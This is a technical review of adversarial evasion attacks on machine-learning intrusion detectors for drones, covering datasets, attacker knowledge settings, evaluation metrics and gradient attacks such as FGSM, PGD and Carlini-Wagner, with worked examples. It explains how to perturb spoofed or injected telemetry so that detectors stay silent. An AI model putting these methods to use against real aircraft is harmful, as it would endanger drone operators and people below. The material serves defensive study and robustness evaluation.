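# Adversarial attacks on machine-learning intrusion detectors for drones: white-box, black-box and transfer settings

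## What drone intrusion detectors see and what their attackers may know

An unmanned aerial vehicle (UAV), or drone, is an aircraft that flies without a pilot on board, by remote control or on its own. It depends on radio links and satellite navigation, both of which an attacker can jam or forge. An intrusion detection system (IDS) monitors the drone's data and raises an alarm when they look like an attack. Many recent detectors are machine-learning models, which learn to distinguish normal from hostile data using recorded flights instead of hand-written rules.

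A small, calculated change to the input can make a trained model accept an attack as normal. Researchers call this an evasion attack, and its effect depends heavily on what the attacker knows. An attacker who has the model can compute the change directly (the white-box setting). Otherwise, the attacker must either probe the model from outside or develop the change on a substitute model and hope it also works on the target.

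### From sensor to alarm

*Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (Rout and Kumar, 2025) describes the parts that nearly all civilian drones share. Gyroscopes, accelerometers, a magnetometer, a barometer and a GPS receiver measure how the aircraft is turning, moving and climbing. A flight controller turns these readings into motor commands. A radio link, often Wi-Fi on small models, connects the aircraft to a ground station, where the operator plans the route and monitors the telemetry, the stream of position, speed, attitude (tilt and heading) and battery readings that the drone sends back.

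A state estimator, commonly a Kalman filter, sits between the sensors and the flight controller. It predicts the next reading from the drone's last known state, compares the prediction with the measurement, and corrects its estimate. The difference between prediction and measurement is called the residual. A large residual indicates a problem, which may be a gust of wind, a failing sensor or a forged reading.

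*AI-driven Intrusion Detection for UAV in Smart Urban Ecosystems* (Khanfor, Hamadi and colleagues, 2026) compares several points at which a detector can tap this flow. An onboard detector reacts fastest and keeps working when the link drops, but it uses battery and processing power that the drone also needs for flight, and a lone aircraft has little context for ruling out false alarms. A detector at the ground station or in the cloud has more computing power and the history of the whole fleet, but it responds later and depends on the link. Neighbouring drones that check one another, or computers near the flight area, fall between these two options.

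A detector's placement also determines which version of the data it receives. Richeson, Aboelmagd and colleagues, in *Ensemble Learning-Based Intrusion Detection System for Aerial Base Stations*, flew a small DJI Tello drone while one computer controlled it and another captured the Wi-Fi traffic. During their attacks, the controlling computer logged forged status messages in place of the real ones. A detector on the ground would therefore receive the forged messages, while one on the aircraft could still compare them with the sensor readings.

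In their data, such a detector works with 31 physical features and 34 cyber features. The physical features include coordinates, pitch, roll and yaw, speed and acceleration along each axis, barometric height, battery level, the commanded position and four Kalman-filter residuals. The cyber features describe individual Wi-Fi frames, the units in which the radio sends data, and include frame length, signal strength, noise level, sequence number, and sender and receiver addresses.

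Some of these columns can mislead a detector. In *Cyber-Physical Intrusion Detection System for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, Hassler, Mughal and Ismail deleted frame numbers and timestamps from a similar dataset so that their models would not learn the numbering or the time of day at which they had launched attacks. They also dropped the barometer readings, because air pressure has nothing to do with cyber-attacks. Richeson and colleagues list both the frame number and barometric height, although their later feature selection may have removed them.

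### Two detector designs

A supervised classifier learns from samples labelled benign or malicious. Hassler and colleagues trained four kinds. A support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary between the two classes, and a feedforward neural network learns a more flexible boundary. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) carries information from one time step to the next. A one-dimensional convolutional network slides filters along the time series. Each model assigns a sample to a class, usually by comparing a score with a cut-off.

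The drawback is that someone has to supply the attacks. Park, Park and Kim (2020), in *Unsupervised Intrusion Detection System for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle with Less Labeling Effort*, object that labelling flight data is expensive and that a supervised model cannot recognise a kind of attack missing from its training set. They built a one-class model instead, which learns only what normal flight looks like. Theirs is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. If *f(x)* is the rebuilt version of a sample *x*, the reconstruction error is

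L(x) = ‖f(x) − x‖²

Training only on benign flight keeps this error small for normal samples. In their test, the error rose sharply under attack, but the test covered only two simulated flights, one with 11 seconds of denial of service (flooding a system until it stops responding) and the other with 28 seconds of GPS spoofing.

The detector raises an alarm when the error exceeds a threshold. Richeson and colleagues, who chained two network types into a one-class detector, set the threshold at the median reconstruction error plus 1.5 times the interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of the errors. A few extreme samples barely change this threshold. One-class detectors can also use other models. *Multiclass Classification for Detection of GPS Spoofing and Jamming Attacks on UAVs* (de Lemos and da Silva, 2026) describes MAVIDS, which compared an autoencoder with two other anomaly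 detectors on data from the drone's own sensors. It reached F1 scores of 90.57% for GPS spoofing and 94.3% for jamming. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct.

Training a detector without attack labels reduces its accuracy. On ordinary false data injection, with physical and cyber features combined, the one-class detector of Richeson and colleagues classified 94.5% of samples correctly, compared with 98.9% for their best supervised model, a Transformer. The comparison favours the supervised models because they had trained on that attack.

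One-class models such as autoencoders may be harder to evade than supervised classifiers. A malicious sample evades a supervised classifier if it crosses to the benign side of the decision boundary, even if it resembles no real flight. To evade an autoencoder, the sample must be one that the network reconstructs well, which should usually mean it is close to normal data. However, an attacker who has the autoencoder can still compute changes that bring the sample's reconstruction error below the detection threshold.

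### The data behind the detectors

For years, researchers mostly trained drone intrusion detectors on data that had little to do with drones. Hassler and colleagues tabulated sixteen earlier detectors, eleven of which used network traffic. Eight of those eleven relied on general-purpose datasets such as KDD-Cup-99 and CICIDS-2017, and the other three used simulations, so none used traffic from a real drone. Khanfor and colleagues still criticize this mismatch in 2026, noting that drone control links, unlike office networks, carry short, bursty messages over a noisy radio channel.

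Two public datasets recur in drone studies. Hassler and colleagues recorded the first and released it as *Cyber-Physical Dataset for UAVs Under Normal Operations and Cyber-Attacks*. An 80-gram Tello drone flew back and forth over four floor pads about 76 centimetres apart, 35 times undisturbed and ten times under each of four attacks: forced disconnection, replay of captured commands, a fake access point ("evil twin") and false data injection. The recordings yielded 32,978 cyber samples with 37 features each and 6,236 physical samples with 16 each. After merging, 12,741 benign and 16,843 malicious samples remained.

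Those totals overstate how much independent data the dataset contains. The drone reported its physical state every half second, so 6,236 readings amount to about 52 minutes of data. To merge the two streams, the researchers repeated the latest reading from one stream until a new one arrived, so each physical reading appears in nearly five merged rows on average. Unless a study keeps whole flights together when it splits the data, near-copies of the same moment can end up in both the training and test sets, which would inflate the measured accuracy.

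The second dataset is the *UAV Attack Dataset* of Whelan, Sangarapillai and colleagues, a set of flight logs from drones running the open-source PX4 autopilot. The live logs come from a mid-sized quadcopter subjected to GPS spoofing and jamming in a radio-isolated research facility. The simulated logs cover several kinds of airframe and include attacks with forged GPS messages and floods of "ping" requests. Whelan and colleagues advise using the live data where possible. Because the dataset consists of complete logs, the number of samples depends on how each study divides them. Unlike the Tello data, it contains no captured Wi-Fi frames, so a result on one dataset is weak evidence of how a detector would perform on the other.

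Dataset names vary between papers, so it helps to check which data a paper means. In *UAV-CAS*, Mishra, Bhargava and colleagues (2026) call the Hassler recordings the "UAV Attack Dataset" and the Whelan logs the "UAV Physical Dataset". Their own dataset is larger, with 99,492 network flows from an emulated swarm whose radio model they fitted to outdoor measurements. They built it because they consider existing drone datasets too small or limited to fixed network conditions, whereas a moving drone's link changes constantly.

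### The intrusion and its disguise

Ordinary attacks target the drone. Jamming drowns out the satellite signal, and GPS spoofing replaces it with a forged one that reports a false position. False data injection alters readings or commands in transit between the drone and its controller. In *Impact of Query and Non-Query Black-Box Evasion Attacks on UAV Intrusion Detection*, Aboelmagd, Mishra and colleagues represent the malicious sample as the true sample *x* plus a false component *δ*. In a trial by Richeson and colleagues with a Tello drone, false data injection left the drone about one foot off course.

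Evasion adds a second change, aimed at the detector. If *η* is the perturbation that hides the intrusion, the detector receives

x′ = x + δ + η

The attacker uses *δ* to mislead the drone or its operator and adds *η* to keep the alarm silent. *η* must not undo the effect of *δ*, and it must stay within a set size, called the perturbation budget. Only a test with the drone's control loop running can show whether a real aircraft would still respond to *δ* once *η* is added.

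Richeson et al. and Aboelmagd et al. both describe hiding attacks, but their equations define the evasion sample as a perturbed *benign* sample, with no *δ*. A perturbed benign record contains no intrusion to hide. If the experiments followed these equations, a "missed attack" in the results might have been harmless to the drone.

Some ordinary attacks are also disguised. Hassler and colleagues chose their injected values to keep the estimator's residuals small, and de Lemos and da Silva describe grades of GPS spoofing in which more skilled attackers keep the forged signal's measurements within their normal range. These disguises target physical consistency checks and were not computed against a learned model, so this report counts them as ordinary attacks.

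Evasion also differs from poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the training data so that the model learns incorrectly, whereas evasion changes only the inputs to a trained model. The distinction is one of timing and doesn't depend on how much the attacker knows. *Adversarial Machine Learning Threats to Spacecraft* (Thummala, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) confuses this somewhat by listing poisoning as a typical white-box attack and evasion as a typical black-box one. Evasion works in either setting, and poisoning requires access to the training data more than knowledge of the finished model. *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (2025) classifies attacks more clearly, with separate axes for knowledge, purpose, timing and frequency.

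### What the attacker holds

The false data injection attack of Richeson and colleagues assumes an attacker with partial knowledge of how the aircraft responds to commands, but that attacker might know nothing about the detector. The settings in the table below describe only what the attacker knows about the detector.

| What the attacker holds | What it makes possible | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| The model's architecture and parameters, and so its gradients | Computing the perturbation on the detector itself | White-box |
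| Some inside knowledge, such as the training data or the exact feature list, but no parameters | Training a close copy, or knowing which inputs to change | Gray-box |
| The detector's numerical score for each input submitted | Estimating gradients from small changes in the score | Query-based, with scores |
| Only the label, benign or malicious | Searching for the boundary by trial and error | Query-based, labels only |
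| No access to the detector, only data from a similar drone | Computing the perturbation on a surrogate model | Transfer |

A gradient here is the list of rates at which the model's error changes with each input feature, and the attacker uses it to find the most effective alteration.

Definitions of white-box and black-box attackers vary slightly. Aboelmagd and colleagues require a white-box attacker to know the detector's architecture, parameters and gradients, while *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense* also requires access to the training data. Knowing the parameters and how the detector prepares its inputs is enough to compute an evasion. Aboelmagd and colleagues also let a black-box attacker know the format of the data, which others might call gray-box.

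That concession matters because their target detector reads 65 features, while the public Tello dataset on which their attacker trains a surrogate has 53. A perturbation computed on one feature set can't be applied to the other until someone matches the columns, so a transfer attack assumes the attacker knows the feature list, even without ever having accessed the detector.

Researchers classify transfer attacks differently. Thummala and colleagues treat them as a third category beside white-box and black-box attacks, while Aboelmagd and colleagues count them as "non-query" black-box attacks. From here on, this report uses "query-based attack" and "transfer attack" as separate terms. Both are black-box in the broad sense that the attacker lacks the target's parameters, but a query-based attacker needs answers from the detector, while a transfer attacker needs data good enough to build a stand-in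 model.

*Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense* dismisses white-box attacks as unrealistic because outsiders cannot see inside a deployed detector. That is fair for a model on a company's server, but less convincing for a detector inside a drone anyone can buy, since Khanfor and colleagues count unsecured debugging ports and access during maintenance among the weak points of drone hardware. Querying a detector is also difficult, because its alarms go to the operator and an attacker on the ground may never learn whether one sounded. Someone who owns an identical drone could query its detector at leisure, but might then be able to extract the model too.

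### How few drone studies test evasion

Tariq, Ahanger and Ahmed (2026), in *Systematic review of trends in deep learning for UAV cybersecurity*, started from 849 records and kept 57 studies. Their table of work on adversarial training and distillation, two ways of hardening a model, has two entries, and only one is an intrusion detector. The other is a network that steers a drone by camera. The intrusion detector study used distillation mainly to shrink the model, and the results listed are the model's size, speed and accuracy on malicious traffic, with no figure for inputs crafted to fool it. Tariq and colleagues list the lack of repeatable adversarial stress testing among the field's main gaps.

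The attacker model in the survey by Khanfor and colleagues covers radio interference, replayed traffic, tampering during maintenance and the use of small drones as intruders. It does not include an attacker who computes inputs to fool the detector, though robustness is one of the survey's ten research directions.

The count in the systematic review is probably too low, because its search favoured journal articles up to 2025 and work on a young topic tends to appear first in conference papers and preprints. Richeson and colleagues believed that no earlier work had tested a drone intrusion detector against evasion. Aboelmagd and colleagues, writing later, found one study of black-box evasion on drones, which dealt with images, not telemetry. In *Generative Adversarial Evasion and Out-of-Distribution Detection for UAV Cyber-Attacks*, Panda and Guo (2025) trained a neural network to rewrite known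 attacks so that a detector would classify them as benign. Even with studies like this included, the evidence comes from a handful of experiments, two of which share authors and the same Tello recordings.

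## How the success of an attack is measured

The results quoted so far are mostly accuracies and F1 scores, the usual measures of how well a detector handles ordinary attacks. They are poor measures of evasion because disguising malicious samples increases only the number of missed attacks, while accuracy is also calculated from benign samples, which the attacker leaves unchanged.

### Counting errors

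Comparing a detector's decisions with the true labels gives four counts, together known as a confusion matrix.

| | Detector raises an alarm | Detector accepts the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious sample | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN) |
| Benign sample | False positive (FP) | True negative (TN) |

In an invented test set of 1,000 benign and 1,000 malicious samples, a detector catches 990 of the malicious ones and raises 10 false alarms. An evasion attack then cuts the number caught to 500. Half of the malicious samples now get through, but accuracy falls only from 99% to 74.5% because the detector still correctly accepts 990 benign samples.

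If the set still has 2,000 samples but only 10% are malicious, the same attack reduces the number of malicious samples the same detector catches from 198 to 100 out of 200, while accuracy falls from 99% to 94.1%. Even an attack that hid all 200 would leave accuracy at 89.1%.

| Measure | Formula | 1,000 malicious of 2,000 | 200 malicious of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate (recall) | TP / (TP + FN) | 99% → 50% | 99% → 50% |
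| False alarm rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 1% → 1% | 1% → 1% |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all samples | 99% → 74.5% | 99% → 94.1% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 99% → 98.0% | 91.7% → 84.7% |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 99% → 66.2% | 95.2% → 62.9% |
| Balanced accuracy | ½ [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)] | 99% → 74.5% | 99% → 74.5% |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)] | 0.98 → 0.56 | 0.95 → 0.62 |

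*A Critical Assessment of Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection* (2024) found unequal classes in every public intrusion dataset it examined, and in two of them the larger class made up at least 99% of the samples. It recommends balanced accuracy and the Matthews correlation coefficient. In the example, balanced accuracy stays the same when the class mix changes, but it falls by only 24.5 points when the detection rate falls by 49.

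In the Tello recordings of Hassler and colleagues, by contrast, 57% of the merged samples are malicious. Real flights surely contain far fewer attacks, which would lower a detector's precision. If one sample in a thousand were malicious, a detector that caught 99% of malicious samples and misclassified 1% of benign ones would have a precision of about 9%, meaning that about ten of every eleven alarms would be false. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends precision and recall when attacks are rare, but warns that both can mislead when a dataset contains too many attacks.

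The false alarm rate stays at 1% in the example because the attacker does not alter benign data. *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation* (2025) therefore reports mainly recall under attack. The false alarm rate still matters, since anyone can raise a detector's recall by lowering its alarm threshold. To account for this, *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) sets each detector's threshold so that 1% of benign validation samples exceed it, then compares detection rates. The false alarm rate was slightly above that target, at 1.4% to 1.6%, when the test traffic came from later in the recordings than the training traffic.

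### Which samples to count

The attack success rate is the share of adversarial malicious samples that the detector classifies as benign. If every malicious sample in the test is adversarial, this rate equals one minus the detection rate. It also counts samples that the detector would have missed without the attack.

An attack's success rate should be calculated only over the malicious samples that the detector caught before perturbation. Suppose a detector misses 400 of 1,000 malicious samples before perturbation and 500 afterward, including the original 400. The attack turned 100 of the 600 detections into misses, so its success rate is 16.7%. Dividing all 500 misses by 1,000 would give 50%, which wrongly credits the attack with the 400 samples the detector already missed.

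*PhantomCall* (2026), a study of malware detectors, and Li's *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) both count success this way. Li's main success rate also includes benign traffic misclassified as an attack, but Li reports a separate "evasion" rate for attack samples alone. Even that rate can include a flooding attack mistaken for a scan, which would still set off an alarm, because Li's classifiers distinguish several kinds of attack.

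The stricter success rate counts only the samples that a detector caught before the attack, so each detector is judged on a different set. A weak detector is judged only on samples that are easy to detect. Studies should therefore also report the detection rate before and after the attack.

The success rate of a transfer attack also depends on the choice of denominator. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020) reports white-box success as a share of all attempts, but transfer success as a share of only the examples that fooled the source model. One of its attacks had an average transfer rate of 73% between models of the same type. If half of all attempts had fooled the source model, and the attacker sent only those examples, about 36 of every 100 malicious samples would evade the target model.

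Unperturbed attacks in the test set dilute the damage further. If a share *w* of the malicious samples is adversarial, the measured detection rate is

R(mixed) = (1 − w) × R(clean) + w × (1 − ASR)

where R(clean) is the detection rate on unperturbed attacks and ASR is the success rate over all adversarial samples. Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, tested fifteen network detectors on such a mixture, with 230,879 ordinary attack samples and 205,224 adversarial ones. Average recall fell from 0.87 to 0.67, which looks moderate. The average attack success rate was 0.56, so the detectors caught only 44% of the adversarial samples. Putting these numbers into the formula gives 0.67, as reported. (Alatawi's abstract gives the average success rate as 0.41, which does not fit.)

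### How large a change the attacker may make

A success rate means little without the perturbation budget, and a budget needs a way to measure size. For a perturbation *η* with components *η*ᵢ, one for each feature, the two common choices are

‖η‖∞ = max |ηᵢ|  and  ‖η‖₂ = √(Σ ηᵢ²)

The L-infinity norm is the largest change an attack makes to any single feature. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and altered samples. Some studies also report L0, the number of features changed. *SDN-Based False Data Detection With Its Mitigation and Machine Learning Robustness* (2025), on networks inside cars, reports the average of each alongside the attack success rate.

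Under an L-infinity budget, the attacker can change every feature by the full amount at once, whereas an L2 budget is shared among the features. *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability* (2026) uses L2 budgets of 0.04 to 0.15 on 76 features scaled from 0 to 1. Spread evenly, the 0.15 budget allows a change of only 0.017 per feature. An L-infinity budget of 0.1 on the same features, though numerically smaller, would allow an L2 distance of up to 0.87, nearly six times as much.

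Scaling causes a second mismatch. Before training, researchers usually bring features to a common scale by standardising or min-max scaling them. Standardising subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, so an epsilon of 0.5 is half a standard deviation. Min-max scaling maps the smallest observed value to 0 and the largest to 1, so an epsilon of 0.1 is a tenth of the observed range.

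Suppose a drone's recorded height runs from 0 to 50 metres, with a standard deviation of 4 metres because the drone spends most of its time near cruising height. The two budgets then convert as follows.

| Budget | Change in height | Same change on the other scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, standardised | 0.5 × 4 m = 2 m | 2 / 50 = 0.04, min-max |
| 0.1, min-max | 0.1 × 50 m = 5 m | 5 / 4 = 1.25, standardised |

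The budget with the smaller number allows the larger change. Min-max budgets also depend on the most extreme reading in the data, so one faulty height of 200 metres would make the same budget of 0.1 allow a change of 20 metres.

Zaro standardises the logarithms of network features, so a change within the attack budget (epsilon) multiplies or divides a feature instead of adding to it or subtracting from it. An epsilon of 0.2 lets the attacker multiply or divide a typical feature by about 1.9, and 0.5 by about 5. Zaro uses the larger budget only as a stress test. Li uses min-max scaling and notes that a change of 0.05 amounts to several thousand bytes in a byte count. The same change gives an impossible value to a flag that can only be 0 or 1. When Li rounded whole-number features on one dataset, the attack success rate fell by 22% to 26% at budgets of 0.15 and above.

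The number of features the attacker can change also matters. Zaro's attacker can change 42 of 82 features, and Li's can change between 14 and 27, depending on the dataset. Budgets from different studies can be compared only after converting them to physical units, feature by feature, and checking which features the attacker could change. Comparing white-box and transfer attacks within one study at the same epsilon avoids most of these problems.

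### A single score

Alatawi proposes combining three measures in a Robustness Index:

RI = (BA + F1 − ASR + 1) / 3

BA is balanced accuracy and F1 is the F1 score averaged across classes, both computed on a test set that includes adversarial samples. The index runs from 0 to 1. It makes many detectors easy to rank, and it penalises a detector that resists evasion only by performing badly on everything else.

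The penalty is rather weak. In the balanced example above, the detector under attack has a balanced accuracy of 0.745, an average F1 of 0.73 and an attack success rate of 0.5, which gives an index of 0.66. A useless detector that raises an alarm on every sample still scores 0.61, because no attack gets past it.

The index also depends on the test set. When 10% of the samples are malicious, the detector under attack scores 0.68 instead of 0.66, even though the detector and the attack are the same. Adding unperturbed attacks raises the score further. Alatawi's undefended models sort samples into two classes, while the defended ones add a third class, "adversarial", so their average scores of 0.68 and 0.80 come from different tasks. A missed adversarial sample counts three times, since it lowers the first two terms and raises the third. Nothing in the formula justifies that weight for a drone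 operator, who might care far more about missed attacks than false alarms, or the reverse. Alatawi presents the index as a supplement to its three components, which is the safest way to use it.

### Queries, flights and metres

All of these measures treat a sample as a row of numbers. They don't account for the resources an attack requires or its effect on the aircraft.

For query-based attacks, the obvious cost is the number of queries. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that a total is not enough, because a query that the detector flags may expose the attacker. They write the cost as

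cost = Q(total) × c₀ + Q(flagged) × c(flagged)

where *c*₀ is the basic cost of any query and *c*(flagged) the extra cost of one that triggers a response. They recommend reporting both counts, so that readers can supply their own costs. In their tests on images, at least half of the queries made by existing attacks were flagged. Against a drone in flight, each of those could be an alarm on the operator's screen. Li's transfer attacks also use about 400 queries per sample on one dataset, but they all go to the attacker's own surrogate, where nobody sees them.

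A false alarm rate that is low per sample can still produce false alarms on most flights. *UAV-SEAD* (2026), a dataset of real drone flights, contains 1,396 flights totalling just over 52 hours, or about two and a quarter minutes each. A detector that checked two samples a second, with a 1% false alarm rate per sample, would raise between two and three false alarms on an average flight. If the errors were independent, 93% of harmless flights would have at least one. Real errors tend to cluster, so fewer flights would be affected, but the detector would still be hardly usable without some rule for combining alarms.

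Scores for short windows of data have the same weakness. *AeroTSBoost* (2026), which detects anomalies in drone telemetry, adds an F1 score for whole events because window scores do not show whether alarms match real incidents. *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery* (Panda, 2026) reports the percentage of simulated flights that set off an alarm, the percentage that reached their goal and the percentage that ended in a collision. A per-flight alarm rate should be reported with the rate on undisturbed flights. It also does not show when the alarm went off, which matters because an alarm just before a crash is of little use.

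Physical deviation measures how far an attack moves the drone from its intended path without triggering an alarm. Kim, Narendran and colleagues (2024), in *Predictable by Design, Vulnerable by Nature*, report up to 2.5 metres against one detector that checks the state estimator. This measure still works when the attacker adapts to the alarm threshold. Such an attacker always stays just below the threshold, so the detection rate is zero at every setting, but a stricter threshold may reduce how far the attacker can push the drone off course. A stricter threshold also causes more frequent false alarms, so it is more useful to compare detectors on both metres of undetected deviation and flight time between false alarms than on detection rate alone.

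## White-box attacks computed from the detector's own gradients

An attacker who has a copy of the detector can calculate which readings to alter and in which direction. Developers train a neural network by calculating how its error changes with each parameter, then adjusting the parameters to reduce the error. The same calculation, called backpropagation, also gives the gradient of the error with respect to the input features, so the attacker can adjust the input instead.

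Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper that first appeared in 2013, put the problem in a form that later attacks still use. If *g(x)* is the detector's score and a positive score raises the alarm, the attacker tries to

minimise g(x′) subject to d(x′, x) ≤ d(max)

where *d* measures the distance from the original malicious sample. Their attack moves the sample downhill on *g* in small steps, and they used it to get malicious PDF files past malware detectors. They kept lowering the score after it had crossed zero, because a defender can catch a sample that has barely crossed by shifting the threshold slightly.

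### A single step

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced the search to one step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here *J* is the model's loss (its error on the sample), *θ* its parameters and *y* the true label. The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient component, so every feature with a non-zero gradient moves by the full budget *ε*. The attack requires one backpropagation pass.

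Papers write the step with either a plus or a minus, and the right choice depends on the label in the loss. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, use both forms. For a malicious sample that should look benign, they become

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, malicious))

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, benign))

An untargeted step adds the gradient of the loss for the true label, which moves the input away from the correct answer. A targeted step subtracts the gradient of the loss for the label the attacker wants, which moves the input towards that label. In a detector with only two classes, the two steps are identical, because anything that makes "benign" more probable makes "malicious" less probable. Subtracting the gradient for the true label is an error that makes the intrusion easier to detect.

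A toy detector with three features makes the arithmetic visible. Its score is

g(x) = 1.2x₁ − 0.8x₂ + 0.5x₃ − 0.5

and it raises an alarm above 0. The malicious sample (1.0, −0.5, 0.6) scores 1.2 + 0.4 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 1.4. The gradient of a linear score is simply its weights, so the attacker lowers the first and third features and raises the second. With a budget of 0.6, the sample changes as follows.

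| Feature | Weight | Original value | Change | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1.2 | 1.0 | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| x₂ | −0.8 | −0.5 | +0.6 | 0.1 |
| x₃ | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.0 |

The new score is 0.48 − 0.08 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.1, so the detector raises no alarm. A step of size *ε* lowers the score by (1.2 + 0.8 + 0.5)*ε* = 2.5*ε*, so it evades the detector only if *ε* is above 1.4 / 2.5 = 0.56. At *ε* = 0.5, the score would still be 0.15. Of the eight ways to move all three features up or down by 0.6, only this one evades the detector.

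An attacker needs a much smaller step when the detector has more features. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that if *n* weights have an average magnitude *m*, the step shifts a linear score by *εmn*. The toy weights average 0.83. If a detector had 65 weights of that size, one for each feature in the Tello recordings of Richeson and colleagues, the step would lower its score by about 54*ε*, and a sample scoring 1.4 would evade detection at an *ε* of about 0.026. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, because their typical effect grows only with the square root of *n*. In this example, they would typically shift the score by about 6.7*ε*, an eighth of the shift from the calculated step.

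The example is somewhat exaggerated. A real detector with more features may also give malicious samples higher scores, and no attacker can set all 65 features freely.

For a linear model, FGSM finds the most damaging change the budget allows. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to raise a linear classifier's error in telling handwritten 3s from 7s, which went from 1.6% to 99%. They argued that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because they behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later contradicted that assumption by showing that the network's response is less linear between an image and its FGSM counterpart than in a random direction. FGSM still works on deep networks, but the gradient at the start of a long step can be wrong by the end of it.

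### Many small steps

Kurakin and colleagues' basic iterative method (BIM) recalculates the gradient along the way. Starting from x⁽⁰⁾ = x, it repeats

x⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾ = Clip { x⁽ⁱ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x⁽ⁱ⁾, malicious)) }

with a step size *α* smaller than *ε*. After each step, the clip function pulls back any feature that has moved more than *ε* from its original value. On photographs, Kurakin and colleagues found that BIM did more damage than the single step at small and moderate budgets, with finer changes to the image.

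Projected gradient descent (PGD) is nearly the same attack. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) start it from a random point inside the budget. They also replace clipping with a projection, which returns the sample to the nearest point in whatever set of changes the attacker is allowed. For a drone, that set could hold some features fixed and give others their own limits.

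The random start helps PGD avoid a path that leads to a weak attack. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 starting points around each of five images, and the final losses were all close together. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, and called PGD a universal "first-order adversary". Their evidence comes from handwritten digits and small photographs. It is a good reason to try PGD on telemetry, but doesn't establish that PGD finds the worst case there.

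### The smallest change that works

FGSM, BIM and PGD fix the budget and look for the most damage. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, turned the problem round and looked for the smallest change that fools the model. For a detector with two classes, the L2 version of their attack is

minimise ‖η‖₂² + c · f(x + η)

f(x′) = max( Z(malicious) − Z(benign), −κ )

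*Z* is the network's raw score for each class, before conversion to probabilities. The first term keeps the change small. The second term decreases as the malicious score falls toward the benign one, and *κ* sets how far below the benign score it should go. The constant *c* balances the two terms. The sample barely moves if *c* is too small, and changes more than necessary if it is too large. Carlini and Wagner searched for the best *c* in 20 rounds of up to 10,000 steps each, and used a change of variables to keep every feature within its valid range.

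On the toy detector, with the score used in place of the difference between the two *Z* values and *κ* set to zero, the alarm stays on for any *c* below about 1.2. For larger *c*, the attack produces the change (−0.72, +0.48, −0.30), which brings the score exactly to zero. This change is slightly smaller than the FGSM step to the same boundary in the L2 norm (0.92 versus 0.97), but larger in the L∞ norm, because it alters the first feature by 0.72 while FGSM needs only 0.56.

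Carlini and Wagner tested their attack on networks retrained with defensive distillation, a method that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Their attack succeeded every time, showing that the networks had never been robust and that the earlier attacks had been too weak to reveal it. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still uses this attack alongside FGSM, which is weaker but needs less computation.

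Even a well-known attack can be weak if its code is poor. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks on image classifiers, giving each the same number of calls to the model. Only a few came close to the best result, and implementations of the same attack gave noticeably different results. The researchers also found five programming errors in the implementations. So when a detector withstands a gradient attack, the attack's settings deserve as much scrutiny as the detector.

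### Autoencoders and decision trees

A one-class autoencoder has no "malicious" score to lower, so the attacker lowers its reconstruction error *L(x)* instead:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x))

The minus sign is correct here because the attacker wants to reduce the error. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) uses the opposite sign because those detectors classify images with low error as fake.

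For example, an autoencoder might receive two standardised features, commanded speed and measured speed, which match in normal flight. It has learned to rebuild both as their average, and it raises an alarm when the error exceeds 0.1. A false reading produces the sample (1.0, 0.2), which the autoencoder rebuilds as (0.6, 0.6), with an error of 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32. A step with *ε* = 0.2 changes the sample to (0.8, 0.4) and reduces the error to 0.08, below the threshold.

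The attack succeeded by halving the difference between the two speeds, but that difference was the intrusion itself. Evading a good autoencoder tends to partly correct the false data that the evasion was meant to hide. This protection depends on how well the autoencoder has learned normal flight, because a flexible network may also reconstruct some abnormal samples well, and gradient descent can find them efficiently.

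Researchers have shown that white-box attacks threaten detectors outside aviation. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (2019) describes an iterative white-box attack on autoencoders that monitor industrial sensors. *Trustworthy Anomaly Detection* (2022), a survey, concludes that FGSM and PGD also work against autoencoders, and that the usual defences for classifiers do not protect autoencoders very well.

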